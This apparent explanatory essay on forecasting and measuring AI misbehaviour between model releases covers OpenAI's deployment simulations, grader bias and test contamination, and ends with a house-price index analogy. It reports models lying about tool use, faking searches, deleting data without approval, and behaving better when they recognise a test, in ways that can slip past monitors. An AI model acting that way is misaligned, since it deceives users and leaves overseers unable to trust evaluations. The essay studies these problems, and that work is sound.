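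They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumes that each rate will be the same as in the previous version. The other uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real inputs that had made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI already used to assess new releases. Because OpenAI chose these prompts for earlier models' failures on them, the results are subject to regression to the mean and the other distortions described in the previous section. OpenAI has these prompts only for disallowed content.

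Challenging prompts produce failure rates far above those in normal use, so the researchers had to convert the test results into estimates for normal use. For each category, they fitted a line relating three earlier models' test results to their real rates, then used it to estimate GPT-5.4's rate. A line through three points can easily be wrong. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 11.4.

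### How often the forecasts were right

Williams and colleagues call a change large if the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The categories that both methods cover had 13 large changes over the three releases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%).

Part of that gap comes from one category, extremism. No version failed the extremism test, so the challenging prompts could not predict any of the three large changes there. Of the other ten large changes, the simulation predicted nine correctly and the challenging prompts seven. Of the 14 smaller changes, the simulation predicted eight correctly and the challenging prompts nine.

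When the simulation predicted a large change, it was right about five times in six, going by the paper's published rates. This figure is more useful to a developer than the simulation's accuracy on changes that turned out to be large, because the developer does not know before release which those will be.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecast rates followed the real ones closely, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

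Those figures are less impressive than they look, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any method that reflects this will produce a high correlation. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

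The researchers registered a formal test in advance. It scores each forecast by how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were correct, then averages the scores over the categories. They submitted forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they improved the simulation and submitted new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They later found and corrected two errors in the comparison figures. For each alternative, the table shows how many categories the simulation forecast better and the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the two methods were equally good.

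| Stage | Against no change | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

There is no good evidence here that the simulation predicts better than assuming no change. The evidence that it predicts better than the challenging prompts is weak, because the forecasts made before release did not pass the test. The final result barely passes, but the researchers say it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

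The individual forecasts varied widely in quality. The rates below are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needlessly asking for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
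| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its predictions were closer to the actual rates than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. They were closer in only three of the nine more stable categories, because the simulation's errors were often larger than the actual change.

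The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, and it implied a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate when the rate actually tripled. Leaving out calculator hacking would make the simulation about as accurate as the no-change assumption, but not more accurate, so this miss alone does not explain the failed test.

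The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one known case to detect, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of the simulated replies would have caught it before release. This is encouraging, but the behaviour was fairly common and they already knew about it. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and an audit of real conversations found none. That conclusion assumes that the audit always notices a behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

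OpenAI estimates that replaying conversations can't detect failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, so developers still need tests designed to find such failures.

### Faulty replay or different conversations?

A forecast can fail because the simulation does not behave like the real product, or because people's conversations with the new version differ from the older conversation prefixes used in the replay. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these two causes by replaying real GPT-5.4 conversations and having GPT-5.4 respond again.

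| Rates compared | What differs between them |
|---|---|
| r(5.4 → 5.4) and r(5.4) | Simulated or real environment |
| r(5.4 → 5.2) and r(5.4 → 5.4) | Source of the prefixes |
| r(5.4 → 5.2) and r(5.4) | Both |

The ratios multiply:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the full forecast error. The first factor on the right is the error from using GPT-5.2's prefixes, and the second is the error from the replay environment. If one is too high and the other too low, they partly cancel, so an accurate forecast does not prove that either error is small.

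The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have accounted for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the product's, a problem they have since fixed.

Before a release, developers can measure errors from the environment by replaying the old version's conversations with the old version and comparing r(Y → Y) with r(Y), but they can't measure errors from the prefixes until people are using the new version. It is therefore reassuring that the prefixes mattered less, though this result comes from two similar releases a few months apart. People may use a version with a major new ability for quite different work, and the researchers caution against applying their result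 to such a release.

The choice of weeks matters too. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one version than between versions. OpenAI also updated its system prompts during those weeks, so not all of the variation came from users. Still, Williams and colleagues suspect they should have used only the most recent conversations instead of drawing from the whole period.

### The conversations left out

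Williams and colleagues sampled conversations at random, but only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, OpenAI employees, developers using the API, the coding tool Codex, and any conversation with an attached file.

They applied the same exclusions when they measured the real rates, so the check after release doesn't cover the excluded traffic. In the first section's example, a company could rerun only 800 of 1,000 inputs and missed that harmful replies had doubled on the other 200, which involved files and tools. A forecast for the 800 could have been perfect, and passed its check after release, without revealing that increase.

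Removing personal details can also affect the results. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would fabricate more facts than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details caused false positives, and that these affected the two versions differently, so they would not cancel out.

### Can the model tell that it is a replay?

Models that recognise a test may behave better than they would in real use, and real conversations contain fewer clues that the model is being tested than invented ones do. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 by having separate copies of the model classify each conversation as real use or a test, and by searching its reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested or graded.

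| | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1–27% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

Replayed conversations were far closer to real use than to any of the conventional tests. But this comparison averages over all kinds of conversation, most of which offer little opportunity for serious misbehaviour, so replays could still look artificial in the few that matter most for safety. The result also comes from chat, where the model needs little beyond the text of the conversation.

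### The same input lasts until the first different reply

Deployment simulation tests one reply per prefix and then stops, because the user's next recorded message was a response to the old version. For example, the user may have written "Lyon" because the old version asked which city they meant. That message no longer makes sense as a reply if the new version guessed Paris and gave a full answer.

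The prefix itself has a related problem, because the old version wrote all the earlier replies in it. Suppose each conversation has two replies, and the old version flatters the user in 20% of first replies. After flattery, either version's second reply is harmful 10% of the time, and otherwise 1% of the time. The new version flatters in only 5% of first replies. The harmful rate for second replies is then

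- 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8% for the old version in real use
- 2.8% for the new version when it replays the old version's prefixes
- 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45% for the new version in real use.

Replay would show no change in the rate for second replies, although the real rate nearly halves. If the new version flattered more often, replay would instead miss a deterioration. A sample that includes first replies would show the change in flattery, but not its later consequences.

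An evaluator can have another AI model play the user, as Kirgis and colleagues did, but the conversations can then diverge, and the result depends partly on how realistic the simulated user is. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates. The small error in estimates from prefixes also suggests that GPT-5.2's earlier replies did not greatly distort GPT-5.4's rates. The result could be different for two releases that differ more.

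The problem is much worse for agents, which carry out tasks by using tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each can change files that later calls depend on. Even if the new version had a 99% chance of making the same call as the old one at each step, the two would make the same first 100 calls only 37% of the time. Once the new version makes a different call, the old recording doesn't contain the result of that call.

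### Simulating the tools

Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second AI model to produce the response that each tool would have given. They gave this simulator four kinds of help:

- the original recording, so that it can return the same result for the same command
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can run commands safely
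- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services.

One test used about 120,000 recordings of OpenAI employees using Codex. A GPT-5.4 judge was shown the real ending of a task and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra help, the judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all the extra help, the judge chose it 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

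This is good evidence that the simulated endings look plausible, but not that the agent would have behaved the same way with real tools. The researchers adjusted the instructions for both simulator and judge over eight rounds, so the simulator may do worse with a judge it had not been tuned with. They also note that the original recording helps less when the new version takes a very different path. So the simulation is probably least accurate on the tasks where behaviour has changed most. They could use only tasks for which the full state of the code had survived.

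As a further check, GPT-5.4's coding tasks were replayed with GPT-5.4 itself. The rates of misbehaviour in the replays were roughly within the error bars of the real rates.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI piloted the method in the safety report for GPT-5.4, known as a system card, and has since used it in other system cards. The GPT-5.5 card, published in April 2026, described the method as experimental and warned of "significant biases" in some estimates. In replayed coding tasks, GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4, but nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor.

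By July, OpenAI had switched to comparing two simulations. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and predicted changes from the difference between the results. As with a biased grader, a flaw in the simulation that affects both versions equally then cancels out, unless the flaw hides the behaviour altogether.

In the card, OpenAI predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall. It expected disallowed sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses about mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI counted a change as significant at the 10% level and did not correct for testing many categories, so about one unchanged category in ten could appear to have changed. It also used Fisher's exact test, which ignores pairing and so can miss changes that McNemar's test would detect.

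The card also reports that GPT-5.5's replayed rates differed from its real ones by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Some of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise. The simulation found no calculator hacking, but this is only mildly reassuring because an earlier version of the simulation had underestimated that behaviour 21-fold.

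OpenAI did not check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against the model's behaviour after release. It had changed the simulation so much since April that it thought a fair comparison was not feasible, and it promised to prioritise such checks in future. Without them, readers cannot tell whether the forecasts have improved since the June study.

In coding tasks, the July simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Monitoring of OpenAI employees' use of the model showed increases of similar size, which supports the simulation. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi took the card as evidence that Sol is too willing to override users' restrictions and has a problem with lying.

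OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports the opposite trend. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The monitor flagged seriously objectionable behaviour in 73 of Sol's replays and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. The card does not report how many tasks were flagged for both versions. But at most 107 tasks can have been flagged for only one version, and the difference is 39, so McNemar's statistic is at least 39² / 107 = 14.2, which makes chance a very unlikely explanation. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

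It is less clear that Astra would behave this much better in real use. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original recordings, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out every task where either version showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but Astra may also have been aware of being tested without putting it into words. The monitor also relies on the model's written reasoning, and according to the same card, Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects.

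### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Auditors outside the company do not have its recent traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

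Estimates from WildChat differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat predictions of which of two models would misbehave less in a given category were right 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. An auditor could use WildChat to look for large differences between versions, but would often be wrong about small ones.

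Some errors were also far larger than the average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. They needed a range of about 11-fold in either direction to cover 95% of the estimates. The errors were much larger in the six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat contains few conversations of that kind. About two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

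Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, presumably because the grader could no longer see how sure the model had been.

Public conversations, unlike private traffic, allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. They compared their ranking of the models with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings share 11 models and put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll do not know whether this is because everyday conversations reveal how a model would behave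 when the stakes are high, or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults.

They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out a preference that both judges share.

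## Does the measurement itself change between releases?

Scores on the same questions can change because other parts of the test have changed. In 1986, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American schoolchildren, seemed to show a steep drop in reading ability since 1984. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that 9- and 17-year-olds did much worse, although 13-year-olds did slightly better. NAEP had reused questions from 1984 but changed their order, the material around them and the timing. Such changes can cause errors large enough to make measurements of small trends unreliable, according to NAEP's *Context Effects*.

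Most members of an expert panel blamed the new test design, but the Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall argued that the decline was real, as Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*. NAEP investigated in its 1988 assessment. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, concluded that reading had declined slightly by 1986 and recovered by 1988. They thought the much larger drop in the original results probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context, though they did not fully understand what had happened. Their advice, which Rothman (1990) quoted in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP had already split its programme in two after the 1986 assessment. One assessment could change with the curriculum, and the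 other kept the same booklets and procedures to measure long-term trends.

When evaluators compare AI models on identical prompts, the grader, the reasoning setting or the software around the model may still have changed. Pairing removes the effect of such changes only if both versions are tested under the same conditions. An evaluator who tests the new version today and reuses last year's scores for the old one will count any change in conditions as a change in the model.

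### People have become harder to please

Human graders can become stricter without anyone changing their instructions. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analyses 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, dated from May 2023 to 14 August 2024. Chatbot Arena users write a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models, and vote for one reply, a tie or "both are bad". The researchers used only the 2,231 pairs in which both models had fixed versions.

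For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 2.1. The average share over the whole period was 17.1%. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Suppose a company has people grade an old version's replies in January and an equally good new version's replies in July. At that rate of change, the rejection rate would be about ten percentage points higher for the new version, and the company would think the update had made the model worse.

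Preferences between paired models were steadier. In 2024, the stronger model in each pair won about two thirds of the votes that picked a winner, with no clear trend over the year. Its share had fallen by as much as nine points during 2023, but Arena had far fewer votes then. Asking people which of two replies is better is therefore safer than comparing approval ratings from different months.

People who kept using the website became stricter over time, and newcomers were stricter from their first vote, so changes in who was voting don't fully explain the stricter votes.

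| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| All votes on the same pair of models | 1.71 points |
| The same voter, over at least a month | 1.90 points |
| The same voter on the same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 points |
| First votes, by the month the voter arrived | 1.25 points |

The researchers identified voters by network address, so some of the voters they counted may be several people. They found that people did not become harsher immediately after seeing a strong model. This suggests that standards rose gradually as people got used to better AI, but we can't tell from the data whether people had higher standards or were reading more closely.

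The main weakness of the study is that the prompts weren't fixed. People may have asked harder questions as time went on, and the public data contain no prompt text. Adjusting for language, subject, difficulty and conversation length only reduced the monthly rise to 1.57 points, and on easy English prompts it was still 1.30. The most direct check used prompts that many people had submitted. The rise was 1.61 points, but there were so few votes on these prompts that the interval runs from about −0.3 to 3.5. Rising standards are the most likely explanation, but harder prompts may account for some of the trend.

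An evaluator can correct for the trend without knowing its cause. For each of 18 models, the researchers estimated how much harsher votes had become each month on pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted this change from the model's own results. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to have become significantly worse, by an average of 1.40 points a month. After it, the average decline was 0.19 points a month. Three models still seemed significantly worse, and one seemed significantly better.

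The correction worked because the trend was much the same for all the models. It also removes real changes in what people need, so the researchers recommend reporting the raw figure as well. The raw figure can be very misleading by itself. Across all of Arena, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, even though models had improved so much that a typical model from the end of that period would be expected to score about 78% against a typical model from the start, counting a tie as half a win.

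Since the data end in August 2024, they cannot show whether people's standards have continued to rise as models have improved.

### When an AI grader is replaced

An AI grader with fixed weights can't become stricter over time, but the company that runs it can retire it. Sprigler and colleagues had to replace both graders for MentalChat16K, a test of counselling replies scored from 1 to 10. They replaced GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4.1, and the original Gemini Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores fell on nearly every measure, with the largest drops in active listening, empathy and considering the person's whole situation. Scores for safety and open-mindedness changed less.

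Some of the drop may have come from changes in the replies rather than the graders. Sprigler and colleagues describe the replies as identical to the originals, but they also report that models failed to produce six of the 2,000, which suggests that the models wrote new replies. On another benchmark, they found that current copies of some open models behaved differently from the copies the benchmark's creators had tested.

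Both new graders scored two releases of Samantha, a small open model, which also allows a comparison that does not depend on the original replies.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, v1.11 to v1.2 | Change | GPT-4.1's scores, v1.11 to v1.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 3.13 to 4.82 | +1.69 | 4.81 to 5.34 | +0.53 |
| Empathy | 3.60 to 5.23 | +1.63 | 4.79 to 5.27 | +0.48 |
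| Safety | 4.16 to 5.15 | +0.99 | 5.06 to 5.42 | +0.36 |
| Clarity and encouragement | 5.25 to 5.85 | +0.60 | 6.17 to 6.11 | −0.06 |

An evaluator who graded the old release with GPT-4.1 and the new one with Gemini would report no improvement in active listening, since the scores are 4.81 and 4.82. Grading the old release with Gemini and the new one with GPT-4.1 would show a gain of 2.2 points. Using one grader for both releases avoids this mistake, but the size of the improvement still depends heavily on the grader, since the gain in active listening is three times as large with Gemini as with GPT-4.1.

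Saved replies let an evaluator check whether a result holds under a different grader, and large changes are more likely to hold than small ones. Kaplan had a second AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rate the replies from the medical-advice experiments from 1 to 7, instead of classifying them as aligned or not. On the self-interest questions, all the large falls caused by harmful training also appeared in the second grader's ratings. The two graders' results differed on a smaller change. After training on correct advice, with reasoning off, Qwen's share of aligned answers rose 5 points according to the first grader, but its average rating from the second fell slightly.

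### Which grading errors cancel out

The cancellation of grading errors described in the first section is only partial, as a little algebra shows. Let h be the true share of harmful replies, s the share of harmful replies that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = s·h + f·(1 − h) = f + (s − f)·h

If s and f are the same for both versions, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

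measured change = (s − f) × true change

The constant f cancels, but the measured change is smaller than the true one unless the grader is perfect. Kaplan tested the classifier on medical answers already known to be right or harmful. It flagged none of the correct answers and 77% of the harmful ones. With reasoning off, it flagged 54% of the answers from a Qwen model trained only on harmful advice. If it missed harmful answers from this model at the same rate, about 70% of the model's answers were harmful.

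A grader that gives top marks to everything cannot detect an improvement. When Sprigler and colleagues used Llama 3.3 to grade counselling replies, it gave an average overall score of 5.00 out of 5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 itself. GPT-5 gave the same three models 4.84, 4.01 and 3.98. An update that moved a model from GPT-4.1's level to Gemini 2.5 Pro's would have raised its average score from GPT-5 by 0.83 points but left its score from Llama 3.3 unchanged.

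Grading errors that affect the two versions differently can make the measured rate change when the true rate has not. Suppose both versions give harmful replies 10% of the time, but the new one words them more politely, so the grader catches 50% of them instead of 80%. The measured rate falls from 8% to 5%. A null test, which compares a version with itself, would not reveal the problem because the same errors occur on both sides.

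Dietz and colleagues describe two ways an AI grader can overrate a new version. AI graders tend to give higher scores to text like their own, so a grader based on the new version may favour it over the old one. Developers may also have used the grader to improve the new version. Dietz and colleagues demonstrated this second problem with 60 search systems and an AI grader called UMBRELA. Initially, rankings based on UMBRELA and on human judgments disagreed about which system was better in about 8% of pairs. The researchers then used UMBRELA's grades to reorder every system's results. Human judgments showed that this improved the results, but UMBRELA greatly overrated the best systems. Twelve scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human judges. Disagreement between the rankings rose to 18% of pairs.

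A developer who trains a new version on an AI grader's feedback should therefore measure the improvement with a different grader and have people check a sample of the results.

### Reasoning can hide a change

Test conditions can also hide a difference completely. Kaplan tested the copies of Qwen trained on medical advice, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the percentage-point change in aligned answers to the self-interest questions, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

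| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

An evaluator who tested the 75% copy with reasoning on would have found nothing wrong. A customer who then turned reasoning off to save money would have gotten aligned answers 30 points less often.

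The model's internal activity supports the results with reasoning off. Kaplan measured how far each copy's activity had moved in a direction associated with power-seeking. The 75% copy had moved 71% as far as the copy trained only on harmful advice, and its answers with reasoning off had also shifted 71% as far.

Even a little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run, the 75% copy dropped 21 points with no reasoning but only 5 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning, even though that limit usually cut the model off before it had finished. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots also seemed to reduce the drop, but by less, and that result is less certain.

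Kaplan found harmful reasoning followed by an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of replies, so the aligned answers don't seem to have been covering for harmful reasoning. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without it. Another is that reasoning gives the model's original safety training more chance to take effect. Reasoning also makes every copy's answers more aligned, which leaves less room for a difference at the top of the scale, but this cannot account for all of a 30-point gap. It is unknown whether changes in larger models are as hard to detect as they were in this one.

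The reasoning setting also affects scores when the model has not changed. The original Qwen gave aligned answers to 83% of the self-interest questions with reasoning off and 96% with it on. An evaluator who tested an old version without reasoning and an identical new version with it would report a 13-point improvement. Since companies change the default amount of reasoning between releases, evaluators should set it themselves and, where they can, test both versions at more than one level.

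### The software around the model

Coding agents depend on software that gives the model instructions and connects it to tools. Parikh tested what agents do when a user insists on something that the project's documentation contradicts. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Gemini CLI, Google's coding tool, and in all six replies in another tool, OpenCode.

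Six replies per tool is very little evidence. If the tool made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 18% of the time, even treating the replies as independent. But the possibility matters because companies often update the agent software along with the model. An evaluator who compares last year's product with this year's measures the change in the whole product, which may be what a customer wants to know. To find out what the new model contributed, the evaluator has to run both models in the same software. If the difference between the models changes depending on whether they run in the old software or the new, a single number can't describe the new model's effect.

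### Models that recognise the test

A new version can also seem to behave better because it recognises more of the tests. Suppose two versions each misbehave in 4% of real tasks, but never when they recognise a test. The old version recognises 10% of the test tasks and the new one recognises 50%. The measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 3.6% to 2.0%, although users will see no improvement.

How often a model recognizes that it is being tested can differ greatly between successive releases. In the replayed coding tasks from the previous section, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested more than three times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Further training can also change the rate. On the same questions, Kaplan's original Qwen and the copies trained on medical advice mentioned being tested in 11% to 15% of replies, while a copy trained on risky financial advice did so in 34%.

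It is much less clear how often recognising a test changes what a model does. When the prompt included 100 examples of harmful medical advice, 75% of replies mentioned testing, the highest rate Kaplan found, but the model's answers to the self-interest questions hardly changed. Answers to the questions that looked most like tests also changed no more or less than the others. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues which found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. These results are somewhat reassuring about models that have drifted by accident, but not about a model that deliberately behaves well during tests. Kaplan notes that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

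### Test questions that reach the training data

A question can stay exactly the same and still come to measure something different. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes a question about acid rain that NAEP used in four science assessments between 1978 and 1988. The question became easier over time, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because students had become better at science.

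Public test prompts carry a similar risk for AI models, because they can enter a newer version's training data. Parikh publishes the prompts used to compare releases and recommends adding new ones alongside the fixed set, but does not measure how much exposure has affected the results so far.

A developer can also train a model on prompts that merely resemble the test. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat during training on coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model looked well behaved in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. An evaluator who used only chat prompts to compare the model before and after the safety training would have concluded that the problem was fixed.

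Dietz and colleagues recommend testing models on newly collected questions and having a trusted organisation keep some questions secret. To check for exposure, an evaluator can run both versions on the public prompts and on new private ones of the same kind. Suppose the old version, which came out before the public set, behaves well on 60% of the public prompts and 58% of the private ones, so the two sets are about equally difficult for it. If the new version scores 80% on the public prompts but only 68% on the private ones, it has gained 20 points on the public set and 10 on the private set. About half of the public gain may therefore come from exposure to those prompts or similar ones, and the 10-point gain is the better estimate of the model's improvement.

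## How do house price indexes handle homes that never resell?

Economists who measure house prices have much the same coverage problem as evaluators. The average sale price can rise just because more expensive houses sold, so many indexes compare two sales of the same house. This keeps differences between houses from affecting the comparison, but it leaves out every house that sold only once. A house corresponds to an input, a period to a model version, a sale price to a score, and a resale to a second score for the same input from another version.

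### Two sales of the same house

Bailey, Muth and Nourse introduced this method, known as repeat sales, in 1963. It starts from a simple model of p(i,t), the logarithm of house i's price in period t:

p(i,t) = h(i) + b(t) + noise

The house effect h(i) covers everything lasting about the house, such as its size and location. The period effect b(t) is the general level of prices. Economists use logarithms because a 10% rise in the market then adds the same amount to every house's figure. If the house sells in period t and again in a later period t′, subtracting the first sale from the second gives

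p(i,t′) − p(i,t) = b(t′) − b(t) + noise

The house effect cancels, just as the shared difficulty of an input cancels in a paired test, so the calculation doesn't require details such as the number of bedrooms.

To estimate the period effects, economists set the first one to zero and make a table with a row for each pair of sales and a column, called a dummy variable, for each later period. In each row, they enter −1 for the period of the first sale, +1 for the period of the second and 0 elsewhere. A least-squares regression then finds the period effects that minimize the sum of squared errors.

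Suppose three houses each sell twice over three periods.

| House | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Change in log price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200,000 | $221,000 | no sale | 0.10 |
| B | no sale | $300,000 | $318,600 | 0.06 |
| C | $150,000 | no sale | $187,000 | 0.22 |

The average sale price rises by 49% and then falls by 3%, although every house gained value between its two sales. The average moves this way mainly because house B is expensive and did not sell in period 1.

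House A's sales give an estimate of 0.10 for b(2). House B's sales give an estimate of 0.06 for the increase from b(2) to b(3), which would put b(3) at 0.16, but house C's sales give an estimate of 0.22 for b(3). With equal weights, the regression divides this difference of 0.06 equally among the three houses, so b(2) = 0.12 and b(3) = 0.20. An index that starts at 100 then rises to 112.7 and 122.1.

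A fourth house that sold only in period 2 would not change these figures, because the regression could fit any sale price exactly by adjusting that house's own effect.

Evaluators can use the same regression to compare several model versions when no input went to all of them. Versions 1 and 2 might share some inputs, and versions 2 and 3 might share others. If every version has answered every input, the regression gives the average paired differences.

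### Weighting by the time between sales

Case and Shiller argued in 1987 that pairs of sales far apart in time are less reliable, because each house has had longer to drift away from the general market. Nagaraja, Brown and Wachter (2014), in *Repeat Sales House Price Index Methodology*, give the variance of the error in Case and Shiller's model as

2σ_u² + (t′ − t)σ_v²

The first term is the noise in the two sale prices, and the second is the drift, which builds up with each period between the sales. Case and Shiller first run the regression without weights, use its errors to estimate the two variances, and then rerun it with less weight on the noisier pairs.

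If σ_u² and σ_v² are equal in the three-house example, the errors for houses A and B each have a variance of 3 units, and the error for house C has a variance of 4. House C's error therefore accounts for 0.024 of the disagreement, and the errors for A and B account for 0.018 each. The period effects become 0.118 and 0.196, and the index ends at 121.7 instead of 122.1.

An evaluator could likewise give less weight to inputs whose two scores come from versions several releases apart. But the weights only reduce noise and do nothing to account for houses that never resell. They may even make coverage worse, because they reduce the influence of houses that go a long time between sales, which are probably the most similar to houses that sell only once.

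### Which houses resell

Repeat-sales indexes can discard most of the data. *Estimating Price Trends for Residential Property* (Clapp and Giaccotto, 1992) reports that Case and Shiller started with 952,606 sales in four cities over 16 years. Only 39,210 of them, or 4.1%, were repeat sales of houses with no apparent changes. The loss was smaller in the 20 US metropolitan areas that Nagaraja, Brown and Wachter studied, where homes that sold only once accounted for between 33% and 64% of sales from 1985 to 2004.

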